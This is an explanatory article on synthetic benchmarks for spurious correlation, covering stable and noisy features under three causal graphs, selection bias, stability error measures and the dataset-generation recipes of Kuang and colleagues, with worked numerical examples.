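# Synthetic benchmarks for spurious correlation: stable and noisy features under three causal graphs

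## Stable features, noisy features and causal graphs

Synthetic benchmarks for spurious correlation are simulated datasets for testing whether a prediction method has learned the right regularities. The researcher writes a rule that produces the answer from some of the inputs, and adds other inputs that are only correlated with the answer. The researcher then varies the strength of that correlation and checks whether the predictions get worse. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) introduced a design of this kind in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, with three versions that differ in the causal link between the two groups of inputs.

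### A dog on grass and a dog in snow

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, illustrate the problem with a classifier for photographs of dogs. Most of the dogs in its training pictures stand on grass. Because training gave the grass a high weight, the classifier succeeds on a new picture of a dog on grass but fails on one of a dog in snow, even though the dog's ears would have been a useful feature in both.

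The label, written Y, is the outcome that the model has to predict, here "dog" or "not a dog". The features are the measurable properties of the picture. Ears are a stable feature, S, which means that they enter the rule generating the label, and this rule is the same everywhere. (Kuang and colleagues use the ears, noses and whiskers of cats as their example.) Grass is a noisy feature, V, which means that it adds nothing about the label once all the stable features are known. "Noisy" does not refer to measurement noise, since a camera may record the grass perfectly.

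An environment is one joint distribution of features and label, which specifies how often each combination of them occurs. A photo archive, a hospital or a year can each be an environment. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* that different schools and hospitals may draw on different populations, in which the same traits are correlated to different degrees. A spurious correlation is a correlation between a feature and the label that can change or reverse in another environment. For example, grass may be correlated with dogs in one photo archive and with sheep in another.

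Other papers define spurious correlation differently. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), statistics and most sciences call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, so that changing one variable would not change the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) bases its definition on relevance to the task. If the aim is to classify a waterbird by its own characteristics, the water behind it is irrelevant, however often the two occur together. Feature names also vary. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses "core" and "spurious", and the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues uses "unstable" where the 2018 paper uses "noisy".

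Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features while P(Y | features), the probability of each label given the features, stays fixed. It can make a model's predictions less accurate. Suppose that in every archive, 90% of pictures with dog-like ears and 10% of pictures without them are labelled "dog", whether or not there is grass. In one archive, 90% of the grassy pictures contain such ears, so the share of grassy pictures labelled "dog" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In a second archive, only 20% of the grassy pictures contain them, so the share is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. A model that answers "dog" whenever it detects grass would be right on 82% of grassy pictures in the first archive and 26% in the second, although the relation between ears and labels is the same in both.

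A model that can also use the ears should not need the grass. With few features and plenty of data, ordinary regression can estimate the true rule well enough, as Kuang and colleagues note. Problems arise when data are scarce or the model has the wrong form. LASSO, a regression method that drops many features to keep the model small, may drop a stable feature and keep a noisy one correlated with it. A misspecified model, whose form cannot express the true rule, has a similar problem that more data will not fix. If the label depends on the product of two stable features and the model is linear, the coefficient of a noisy feature correlated with the product will include part of the product's effect, as Kuang and colleagues derived in 2020.

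### Chains, common causes and common effects

Whether grass correlates with dogs depends on how the data came about, which a causal graph represents. Its arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. Greenland and Pearl (2017) note in *Causal Diagrams* that an effect is direct only relative to the graph, which may omit variables in between. Omitting an arrow from one variable to another means assuming that the first has no direct effect on the second. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value, for instance by splitting the data into groups or entering the variable in a regression.

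*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) lists three patterns that make up such graphs and gives a rule for each. The dental examples below come from *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026), a primer for gum disease researchers.

The chain has the form A → B → C:

social position → knowledge of oral hygiene → gum disease

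People of higher social position know more about oral hygiene and therefore have less gum disease, so the two ends of the chain are correlated. Conditioning on the middle variable removes the correlation. Among people with equal knowledge, social position gives no further clue to the state of their gums, provided that there is no other route between them. (In reality there is at least one, since money also pays for dentists.)

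In the common cause, the arrows leave the middle variable in both directions:

bookshelves ← social position → gum disease

Here people with more bookshelves have less gum disease, although bookshelves have no effect on it. As before, the outer variables are correlated, and conditioning on the middle one removes the correlation.

The common effect behaves in the opposite way:

plaque control → gum disease ← faulty immune response

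The two causes are uncorrelated in the general population but correlated among patients with gum disease. If a patient cleans their teeth well, a faulty immune response becomes the likely explanation for the disease. Conditioning on the middle variable creates this correlation, and conditioning on one of its effects creates a weaker one.

Greenland and Pearl illustrate this with an arithmetic example. Let A and B be independent variables, each either 0 or 1, and let C = A + B. If we keep only the cases where C = 1, then A = 1 − B in every remaining case. Selecting on C makes the two independent variables perfectly negatively correlated without changing any of their values.

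Simulated benchmarks depend heavily on this pattern, because choosing which cases enter a dataset amounts to conditioning. If two variables both influence whether a case is included, the sample can show a correlation that the population lacks. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear and throat infections occur independently, a patient at the clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because they came for some reason.

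Selection can also be partial. For example, a dataset might start with 400 cases with two independent features, 100 for each combination of 0 and 1. Biased sample selection then keeps each case with probability 0.8 if its two features are equal and 0.2 if they differ. About 160 equal cases and 40 unequal ones remain, so anyone who knows one feature can guess the other correctly four times in five. On the scale of the 2018 design, the bias rate r is 0.8, and setting it to 0.2 would reverse the correlation. Sample reweighting, which gives the samples unequal weights, can remove the correlation. Weights of 0.625 for equal cases and 2.5 for unequal ones make all four combinations equally common again. The method that Kuang and colleagues proposed in 2018 searches for weights that do this for all the features at once.

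### The stability assumption and three graphs that satisfy it

The 2018 design rests on one assumption about the features:

P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S), and this distribution is the same in every environment.

In words, once all the stable features of a case are known, the noisy ones give no further information about its label, and the label depends on the stable features in the same way in every environment. In their 2020 paper, Kuang and colleagues assume this only for the average label: E[Y | S, V] = E[Y | S] = f(S), with the same function f in all environments. They write that independence of Y and V given S guarantees this assumption, but it guarantees only the first equality, and f could still differ between environments.

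Under this assumption, the joint distribution of S, V and Y factors into P(S, V) and P(Y | S). Since P(Y | S) never changes, environments can differ only in the distribution of the features, P(S, V). *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (2020) states this as a theorem. The assumption therefore limits the problem to covariate shift.

It can fail when an important variable is not recorded. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) describes a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease risk. If the data do not show who smokes, aspirin use helps predict cancer, but how much it helps depends on each hospital's prescribing policy. Kuang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that there are no unobserved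 confounders (hidden common causes, such as smoking in this example).

Selection can also break the assumption. If a researcher keeps cases according to whether V equals Y, then selection is a common effect of V and Y, and conditioning on S does not remove the correlation this creates between them. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one of their experiments. In another, they selected on V together with a combination of stable features, which leaves the assumption intact.

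All three graphs have an arrow from S to Y and no arrow between V and Y. The table gives the correlations to expect before any selection.

| Setting | Graph | V and Y correlated? | Still correlated after conditioning on S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and V independent | S → Y, with V on its own | No | No |
| S → V | V ← S → Y | Yes | No |
| V → S | V → S → Y | Yes | No |

With S → V, the stable feature is a common cause of V and Y. For example, smoking contributes to gum disease and also turns the fingertips yellow, so yellow fingertips predict gum disease without contributing to it. With V → S, the stable feature is the middle of a chain. For example, social position affects knowledge of oral hygiene, which affects gum disease. Where S and V are independent, no path connects V to Y, so any lasting correlation between V and Y must come from sample selection.

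Kuang and colleagues describe noisy features as having no causal effect on the outcome, but in the V → S graph, V does affect Y, through S. For example, raising people's social position would reduce their gum disease if they learned to look after their teeth as a result. The correlation between V and Y is therefore not spurious under the causal definition, but it is under the definition by environments, because the link between V and S may differ elsewhere, for example in a country where every school teaches children to brush.

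None of the three graphs has an arrow leaving Y, so the label never causes a feature. One could object that being a dog causes an animal to have a dog's ears, and other simulations do let the label cause a feature.

### The stable prediction problem and its two error measures

Most earlier methods for handling a change of environment needed information that a modeller may not have. One family, which goes back to Shimodaira (2000), reweights the training data to resemble the test data, so it requires some knowledge of the test data. Another, which includes the invariant causal prediction of Peters and colleagues (2016), looks for relations that hold in all of several training environments. Kuang and colleagues point out that such methods depend on how diverse those environments are and cannot address a shift that none of them contains. The method of Subbaswamy and colleagues needs neither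 test data nor several environments, but the modeller has to supply a causal graph marked with the parts likely to vary.

Shen and colleagues had already used a single training set, with binary features. In 2018, Kuang and colleagues named the task stable prediction and gave a way to measure performance on it. A method receives data from one training environment, with no indication of which features are stable, and has to predict well across unknown environments. Approaches that use one training environment and approaches that use several both remain in use. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) builds on tests across several training environments, while *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) starts from one observed distribution and creates further environments by reweighting it.

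The yardstick consists of two numbers. With m test environments,

average error = (sum of the errors) / m

stability error = √[ sum of (error − average error)² / (m − 1) ]

These are the mean of the model's error over the test environments and the standard deviation of that error. Two invented models show why one number is not enough:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average error | Stability error |
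|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Model B performs very well in one environment and poorly in another, which the average hides. A low stability error is not enough either, since a model that is equally bad everywhere has a stability error of zero. Kuang and colleagues tuned their methods by minimising the average error plus five times the stability error, which would give 0.25 for model A and 0.95 for model B. The factor of five and the list of environments are both choices. If two more environments resembling environment 1 were added, model B's average error would fall to 0.14, while model A's would stay near 0.20.

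### Why researchers simulate

We can rarely tell from real data which features are stable. Bashir and colleagues stress that data alone cannot prove the assumptions a causal graph encodes. If a model does badly at a new hospital, it may have relied on a noisy feature, or the rule itself may be different there, and we cannot tell which from the error rate.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers usually simulate data. They first choose a causal graph, then write equations that fit it, and let an environment variable alter some of the relations while others stay fixed. They can produce as many environments as the test requires, including ones in which a correlation has reversed. If a model gives weight to a noisy feature, they know this is a mistake because the feature does not appear in the equation that computes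 the label.

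## What the direction of causation implies mathematically

In all three graphs the label depends only on the stable feature S, so the arrow between S and the noisy feature V doesn't matter for a model that uses S correctly. If a model relies on V, the direction of this arrow determines which changes of environment will make its predictions less accurate.

### One linear example for each graph

Suppose there is one stable feature and one noisy feature, both with mean zero, and the label is

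Y = S + e,

where e is random noise, independent of both features. A model that predicts Y from V alone with a straight line makes the smallest squared error when

slope of Y on V = Cov(V, Y) / Var(V).

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two variables move together.

For S → V, let S have variance 1 and let V = S + u, where u is independent noise with variance 1. Then Cov(V, Y) = Var(S) = 1 and Var(V) = 2, so the slope is 0.5. Now suppose that Var(S) rises to 4 in another environment, while V is still S + u. The slope becomes 4/5 = 0.8. The effect of S on V is the same as before, and so is its effect on Y, but V is a better guide to S where S varies more. A model that keeps the old slope of 0.5 has a mean squared error of 1.25 in the new environment, compared with 0.8 for the new slope. (These figures and those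 below leave out the variance of e, which adds the same amount to every error.)

For V → S, let S = V + u, where V and u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then Cov(V, S) = Var(V), so the slope is Var(V) / Var(V) = 1, and it stays 1 if Var(V) changes. If the mechanism changes to S = −V + u in a new environment, the slope becomes −1. A model that keeps the slope of 1 then has a mean squared error of 5, compared with 2 for a model that ignores V and always predicts the average of S.

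If S and V are independent, Cov(V, Y) is zero and so is the slope, whatever happens to either variance.

With both features in the regression, the coefficients a (for S) and b (for V) have to satisfy two equations:

a·Var(S) + b·Cov(S, V) = Cov(S, Y)

a·Cov(S, V) + b·Var(V) = Cov(V, Y)

In the S → V example, the normal equations are a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, which give a = 1 and b = 0. After Var(S) rises to 4, they become 4a + 4b = 4 and 4a + 5b = 4, with the same solution. In the V → S example, they are 2a + b = 2 and a + b = 1, and the solution is again (1, 0). The solution must be the same in each case because Y = 1·S + 0·V + e is already a linear equation in the two features. The only exception is when V copies S exactly, because the regression then cannot determine a and b separately.

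### Which shifts leave V reliable

The same pattern holds beyond straight lines. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes how a causal graph splits a joint distribution into one factor per variable, namely the distribution of that variable given its direct causes. These factors are the causal mechanisms. Under the stability assumption, the distribution of the label given V alone is

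P(Y | V) = Σₛ P(Y | s) · P(s | V),

where the sum runs over all values s of the stable feature. The first factor never changes, so everything depends on P(s | V).

If V causes S, then P(s | V) is itself a mechanism, and the distribution of V does not appear in it. If S causes V, the mechanism is P(V | s), and we need Bayes' rule to turn it round:

P(s | V) = P(V | s) · P(s) / P(V).

This expression contains P(s), the distribution of the cause. When that distribution changes, P(Y | V) generally changes too, even though every mechanism stays the same.

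*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls the two types of shift cause variability and mechanism variability. In its lung cancer example of cause variability, lifestyles and environments differ between cities, but we can assume that they lead to the disease in the same way everywhere. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) defines a mechanism change as the replacement of one factor with another, which can leave the graph the same. Reversing the sign in S = V + u is such a change, since V still causes S afterwards.

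The table shows when a model trained on V alone stays reliable, meaning that P(Y | V) is the same as in training.

| Graph | The cause's distribution changes | The mechanism linking S and V changes |
|---|---|---|
| S → V | Unreliable (slope goes from 0.5 to 0.8 when Var(S) rises to 4) | Unreliable (slope goes from 0.5 to −0.5 when the link reverses) |
| V → S | Reliable (slope stays 1) | Unreliable (slope goes from 1 to −1 when the link reverses) |
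| S and V independent | V is useless before and after (slope stays 0) | There is no such mechanism |

V can be unreliable even when its slope is constant. In the S → V example, suppose the mean of S rises from 0 to 3 while its variance stays at 1. The slope of Y on V is still 0.5, but the best line is now 1.5 + 0.5V, so the old model's predictions are too low by 1.5 on average.

Subbaswamy and colleagues' graphical test gives the same table. The modeller adds a node E for the environment, with an arrow to whichever variable has a changing mechanism or distribution. A predictor is stable if the label is independent of E given the features the predictor uses. For V → S with a shift in V, the graph is the chain E → V → S → Y, and conditioning on V blocks it. For S → V with a shift in S, the path E → S → Y does not pass through V, so it stays open. If the mechanism from S to V changes, the graph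 is E → V ← S → Y. Conditioning on V, a common effect of E and S, creates a correlation between them, and therefore between E and Y. If the mechanism from V to S changes, E → S → Y is open again. Conditioning on both S and V blocks the path in all four cases, which is why the regression on both features always gave (1, 0).

### Predicting from V and intervening on V

A feature can help predict an outcome even if changing the feature would not affect that outcome. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* illustrates this with invented measurements of two genes that have the same strong positive correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B shares a common cause with it. Either gene helps predict the trait when neither gene is altered, but disabling gene A weakens the trait while disabling gene B has no effect on it.

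According to the definition used there, a variable has a causal effect on Y if setting it to different values changes the distribution of Y. Setting a variable from outside removes the arrows into it, because its usual causes no longer determine it. In the S → V example, setting V to v leaves Y = S + e, which has a mean of zero whatever v is, so V has no causal effect on Y. In the V → S example, setting V to v gives Y = v + u + e, so V does have a causal effect, and each unit added to V raises the mean of Y by one.

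That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 definition of noisy features as having no causal effect on the outcome, unless we read "causal effect" as "direct effect". The imprecise wording doesn't affect the mathematics of Kuang and colleagues, which relies on the stability assumption rather than this definition.

On that reading, however, whether a feature is noisy depends on which variables are in the dataset. If the dataset in the V → S example omitted S, the rule would be Y = V + (u + e), and V would count as stable as long as the link between V and S held. Kuang et al. (2020) rule this out by assuming that all stable features are observed. The label "noisy" concerns prediction, so it is not evidence that changing V would have no effect on Y.

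### One distribution, two graphs

The slopes in the examples were 0.5 for S → V and 1 for V → S, which might suggest that the data reveal the direction. In fact the difference comes only from the numbers chosen. Take a different V → S model, in which V has variance 2 and S = 0.5V + w, where w is independent noise with variance 0.5. Then Var(S) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1 and Cov(S, V) = 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly as in the S → V example. If all the variables follow normal distributions, the two models produce identical joint distributions of S, V and Y. No dataset from this environment, however large, could favour one over the other. They disagree only about what happens next:

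| | S → V, with V = S + u | V → S, with S = 0.5V + w |
|---|---|---|
| Var(S), Var(V), Cov(S, V) | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Slope of Y on V in training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope after the cause's variance quadruples | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Change in average Y if we raise V by 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) states that two causal graphs can produce the same distributions if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where two unlinked variables both point to a third. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states the same theorem under its usual name, Markov equivalence.

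The graphs V ← S → Y and V → S → Y are equivalent because they link the same pairs of variables and neither has two arrows pointing into the same variable. Both imply that V and Y are independent given S. Bayes' rule shows why they are equivalent, since P(S)·P(V | S) and P(V)·P(S | V) both equal P(S, V). The graph V → S ← Y is not equivalent to them, because in it V and Y are independent until we condition on S.

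Verma and Pearl describe equivalent models as "experimentally indistinguishable", but this applies only to passive observation. An experimenter who could set V would be able to tell the two graphs apart. Background knowledge can also show which variable is the cause. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) uses the example of German weather stations, at altitudes from 0 to 2,960 metres, where the temperature falls by about one degree per 100 metres. Lifting the thermometer with a balloon changes the temperature it measures, but heating the site does not usually raise the site's altitude, so altitude must be the cause.

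Without such knowledge, further assumptions are necessary. *Latent Instrumental Variables as Priors in Causal Inference* (2020) explains one of them, the independence of cause and mechanism. Different countries have their cities at different altitudes, but the physical relation between altitude and temperature is the same in all of them. Suppose we have data from two environments and assume that they differ only in the cause's distribution. In the S → V example, Var(S) rises from 1 to 4. The slope of V on S is 1 in both environments, while the slope of S on V rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Because the relation from S to V stays fixed, we would infer that S is the cause. This inference fails if the mechanism might also have changed. The stable prediction problem supplies only one training environment, so a method cannot make this comparison anyway.

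### When ordinary regression is enough

A method that cannot learn the direction of the arrow may still learn the right coefficients. If the model has the right form and includes both features, it converges on (1, 0) under either graph, and these coefficients are correct in every environment.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor when the model is correctly specified and only the feature distribution shifts. The result requires enough data and some regularity conditions. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable, which for a linear model with normal noise means ordinary least squares. It needs no data from the test environment and no special weights. Weighting the training samples to resemble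 the test data, the classic remedy for covariate shift, is less efficient in this case.

How much data is enough depends on the shift. In their result, the excess error (the error beyond that of the true rule) is proportional to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training samples and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much the training (source) and test (target) data reveal about the parameters. For linear regression with features of mean zero and noise of variance 1, they are simply the covariance matrices of the features. In the S → V example the trace is 2 if nothing changes and 6 if the link reverses, so three times as many samples make up for the reversal. If V is nearly a copy of S, with Var(u) = 0.01 instead of 1, the trace after a reversal is 402, and it takes about 200 times as many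 samples. Ordinary regression still gets there eventually, but a realistic dataset may be far too small.

Researchers disagree about whether models are ever correctly specified. Ge and colleagues argue that the assumption is increasingly realistic because large modern models are flexible enough to express almost any rule. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) argues instead that correct specification "is never a fact" and that only degrees of misspecification are real. Flexibility also does not automatically secure the theorem's guarantee. The theorem covers models with a fixed set of parameters, and Ge and colleagues cite a proof that the plain fit can be suboptimal for a more flexible, nonparametric class.

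### What a misspecified model does with V

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that when the average label depends on the features in the same way in every environment, the coefficients of a linear regression depend on the distribution of the features if and only if that average is nonlinear in the features. For example, suppose Y = X². The best straight line has a slope of 1 if X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 if X is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Two studies could report these slopes and seem to contradict each other, although Y depends on X in the same way in both. More data would make each estimate more precise but would not remove the difference.

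The one reliable cell for V in the table above needs a qualification. Under V → S, a shift in V leaves P(Y | V) unchanged, but a straight line fitted to Y against V stays the same only if the relation between them is linear.

With two features, the misspecification can also give weight to V when S is in the model. Kuang and colleagues derived how in 2020. Suppose the true rule is

Y = βS + g(S) + e,

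where g is a nonlinear term, such as a square, which the analyst leaves out. If all the variables have mean zero and E[·] denotes an average, the coefficients of the linear regression in a large sample are

b_V = E[V·g(S)] / E[V²] + (β − b_S) · E[V·S] / E[V²]

b_S = β + E[S·g(S)] / E[S²] − b_V · E[S·V] / E[S²]

The correct value of b_V is zero. In the equation for b_V, the first term reflects V acting as a proxy for the omitted g(S), and the second reflects V compensating for an error in the coefficient of S. Both terms depend on averages that involve V, and those averages can differ in the next environment.

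Kuang and colleagues conclude that b_V is biased if V correlates with g(S) or with S. The second condition is too broad. If nothing is missing from the model, g is zero and the equations give b_V = 0 however strongly V correlates with S, as in the linear examples. When V does not correlate with g(S), its correlation with S biases b_V only if S correlates with g(S).

A numerical example shows what is at stake. Let S follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

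Y = S + (S² − 1) and V = (S² − 1) + u, with Var(u) = 2.

In this S → V graph, the analyst fits a linear model that omits the squared term, S² − 1. This term is uncorrelated with S, so the coefficient of S is 1, which is correct. The omitted term has variance 2, V has variance 2 + 2 = 4, and their covariance is 2, so V gets a coefficient of 2/4 = 0.5.

| Model and environment | Error left over | Mean squared error |
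|---|---|---|
| Without V, in either environment | S² − 1 | 2 |
| With V, in training | 0.5(S² − 1) − 0.5u | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| With V, after the link reverses to V = −(S² − 1) + u | 1.5(S² − 1) − 0.5u | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 |

Using V halves the error in training, so any procedure that selects models by their performance in the training environment will favor including it. After the reversal, the error is two and a half times the error without V. Even if the link only disappears, so that V becomes pure noise u, the error is 2.5, which is still worse than leaving V out.

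Even without V, a misspecified model can still be unstable under some shifts. If the mean of S rises from 0 to 1, the error of the model without V increases from 2 to 7, because the straight line was fitted to a different part of the curve. Adding S² to the model would solve both problems.

An analyst who does not know which term is missing needs another way to protect against the error. Ge and colleagues prove that, for certain misspecified models, weighting by the ratio of test to training densities leads to the best fit for the test environment when plain maximum likelihood does not. But computing the weights requires knowing the test distribution, as *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, and that distribution is unknown in stable prediction.

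Kuang and colleagues instead reweight the training data to remove the correlations between features. Their proof that this protects V's coefficient assumes the features are fully independent, but their algorithm removes only linear correlation. In the example above, S and V are uncorrelated, since E[S(S² − 1)] = 0, even though V depends on S. Equal weights would therefore satisfy the algorithm's criterion and leave V's coefficient at 0.5. They note that an analyst can add higher powers of the features to the criterion, which would detect this dependence.

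If S and V are jointly normal, an omitted term gives V no weight in a large sample, whatever the term is and whichever way the arrow points. This is because the part of V that a linear regression on S cannot predict is independent of S, and so of g(S). Variables are jointly normal when they are normally distributed and connected by linear equations. The 2020 simulations use normal features and linear links, so their noisy features can have nonzero weight in a large sample only through biased sample selection.

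## How the three kinds of dataset are generated

Kuang and colleagues build each dataset in two stages. They draw a large pool of samples that follows one of the three graphs, then discard some of the samples to create an environment. The steps below come from their papers, but Kuang and colleagues do not report the probabilities and coefficients that this section derives from those steps.

### The 2018 recipe: binary features

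In 2018, Kuang and colleagues used datasets of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 samples with 20, 40 or 80 features, each equal to 0 or 1. N(0, 1) stands for a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. Choose the number of features, p. Make 40% of them stable and 60% noisy.
2. Generate the features.
   - *S and V independent:* for each feature, draw from N(0, 1). Set the feature to 1 if the draw is at least 0, and to 0 otherwise.
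   - *S → V:* generate the stable features in the same way. For each noisy feature Vⱼ, compute Sⱼ + Sⱼ₊₁ + N(0, 2). Set Vⱼ to 1 if the total is above 1, and to 0 otherwise.
   - *V → S:* do the same with the roles of S and V swapped.
3. Divide the stable features into a linear part and a product part, and compute

   score = Σ αᵢ·Sᵢ + Σ βⱼ·Sⱼ·Sⱼ₊₁,

   where the first sum runs over the linear part and the second over the product part. The coefficients are αᵢ = (−1)ⁱ · (i mod 3 + 1) · p/3 and βⱼ = p/2.
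4. Compute 1/(1 + e^(−score)) + N(0, 0.2). Set Y to 1 if the result is at least 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Apply a selection rule (described below) to each sample, and continue until enough samples remain.

The logistic function in step 4 converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. With coefficients this large, the result is usually very close to one end or the other. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* contains a small version of the recipe that shows how this works. It has five stable and five noisy features, and the score is

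−6.67·S₁ + 10·S₂ − 3.33·S₃ + 5·S₄·S₅.

If only S₂ is 1, the score is 10 and the label is almost certainly 1. The label is random only when the score is zero, which happens if S₁, S₂ and S₃ are all equal and S₄ and S₅ are not both 1. This is true of 3/16 of the pool. Later, selection can easily change the labels of these samples.

The 2018 recipe leaves several gaps for anyone who codes it. First, it does not say whether the second number in N(0, 0.2) is a variance or a standard deviation. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* writes the same noise as N(0, 0.2²), so 0.2 is presumably the standard deviation. In that case, the noise flips 0.6% of the labels whose scores are very high or very low, compared with 13% if 0.2 were the variance. The calculations below apply the same convention to the N(0, 2) in step 2 and assume a standard deviation of 2.

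It is also unclear whether the parents in step 2 are the original normal draws or the 0s and 1s made from them. The paper's notation suggests the normal draws, but the threshold of 1 makes more sense with 0s and 1s. The sum of two such parents averages 1, so half of the child features equal 1, whereas only about a third do with normal parents. The table shows the probability that a child feature equals 1 under each reading.

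| Parents equal to 1 | Neither | One | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary parents | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Normal parents | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The remaining gaps are smaller. With p = 20 there are 12 noisy features but only 8 stable ones, so in the S → V graph the index j has to start again from 1 after the last stable feature. In the V → S graph, the 8 stable features use only V₁ to V₉ as parents, and the other three noisy features cause nothing. Kuang and colleagues also do not specify which stable features belong to the linear part, and the small version uses the first three.

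### The 2020 recipe: continuous features

In 2020, Kuang and colleagues dropped the thresholds and let features and labels take any value. They used 10, 20 or 40 features.

1. Make half of the features stable and half noisy.
2. Generate the features.
   - *S and V independent:* draw auxiliary variables Z₁, Z₂, … from N(0, 1), one more than the number of stable features. Set Sᵢ = 0.8·Zᵢ + 0.2·Zᵢ₊₁. Draw each noisy feature from N(0, 1).
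   - *S → V:* generate S in the same way. Set Vⱼ = 0.8·Sⱼ + 0.2·Sⱼ₊₁ + N(0, 1), where S₁ follows the last stable feature.
   - *V → S:* draw each noisy feature from N(0, 1). Set Sⱼ = 0.2·Vⱼ + 0.8·Vⱼ₊₁ + N(0, 1), where V₁ follows the last noisy feature.
3. Compute the linear part of the rule, S₁/3 − 2S₂/3 + S₃ − S₄/3 + 2S₅/3 − S₆ and so on, repeating the pattern.
4. Add a nonlinear term, either S₁·S₂·S₃ or e^(S₁·S₂·S₃). The total is f(S).
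5. Set Y = f(S) + N(0, 0.3).
6. Apply the selection rule.

The analyst then fits a linear model to all the features, which leaves out the term from step 4. This makes the model misspecified.

Neighbouring stable features have a correlation of 0.24 because they share auxiliary variables. In the two linked graphs, each child has a correlation of about 0.6 with its main parent. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are swapped in the V → S graph, so the main parent of S₁ is V₂ rather than V₁.

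Jiashuo Liu published a simulation of this kind with the code for *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021), a later paper that Peng Cui also co-wrote, and it helps with some of the details. In the file *Selection bias*, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and there is one more auxiliary variable than there are stable features. The code covers only the independent graph, so it does not help with the child noise in the 2018 recipe. Its linear coefficients are 1.5 times those of 2020, so it will not reproduce the 2020 datasets exactly.

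*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) changes the features but keeps the rest of the design. The stable features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9 between any two, and the noisy features are independent of the stable ones before selection. The label has the same linear coefficients and product of three features. In a second version, a randomly initialised neural network with 100 hidden units generates the label, and the analyst fits a network with only 10.

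### Three selection rules

The pool contains one joint distribution. To produce several environments from it, the researchers vary the bias rate r in one of three rules.

In their main 2018 experiments, Kuang and colleagues select samples by whether V matches the label Y. They keep a sample with probability r if V = Y and with probability 1 − r otherwise. As in the earlier example with 400 cases, values of r above 0.5 tend to produce a positive correlation between V and Y, and values below 0.5 a negative one.

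The rule is ambiguous when there are many noisy features. If it required all 12 to equal Y, only one sample in 4,096 would meet the condition in the independent graph, and selection would have almost no effect. A coder could instead apply the rule to one feature at a time and keep the samples that pass every test. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* avoids this ambiguity by selecting on a single noisy feature, V₅.

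**Matching V to a function of S.** In a second set of 2018 experiments, the researchers replace Y in the rule with a number Zᵢ, computed by alternately adding and subtracting six consecutive stable features. (This Z is unrelated to the auxiliary variables of 2020.) They keep a sample with probability r if Vᵢ = Zᵢ and 1 − r otherwise.

Zᵢ can be any whole number from −3 to 3, but Vᵢ is always 0 or 1. If the stable features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, Zᵢ is 0 or 1 in 35 of the 64 possible combinations. In the other 29, Vᵢ cannot equal Zᵢ, so the sample stays in the dataset with probability 1 − r whatever Vᵢ is.

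**Keep V close to f(S).** The 2020 rule replaces the all-or-nothing match with a distance:

D = |f(S) − sign(r)·V|,

where sign(r) is 1 for positive r and −1 for negative r. A sample stays with probability |r|^(−5D). The bias rate runs from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, excluding −1 and 1 themselves, at which every sample would stay. Positive values favour samples in which V is close to f(S), and negative values favour those in which V is close to −f(S). The table shows the acceptance rates for three bias rates.

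| Bias rate | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 or −1.3 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 1.7 or −1.7 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 3 or −3 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

For example, suppose f(S) = 0.9 and V = 0.4. At r = 1.7, D is 0.5 and the sample stays with probability 0.27. At r = −1.7, D is 1.3 and the probability is 0.03.

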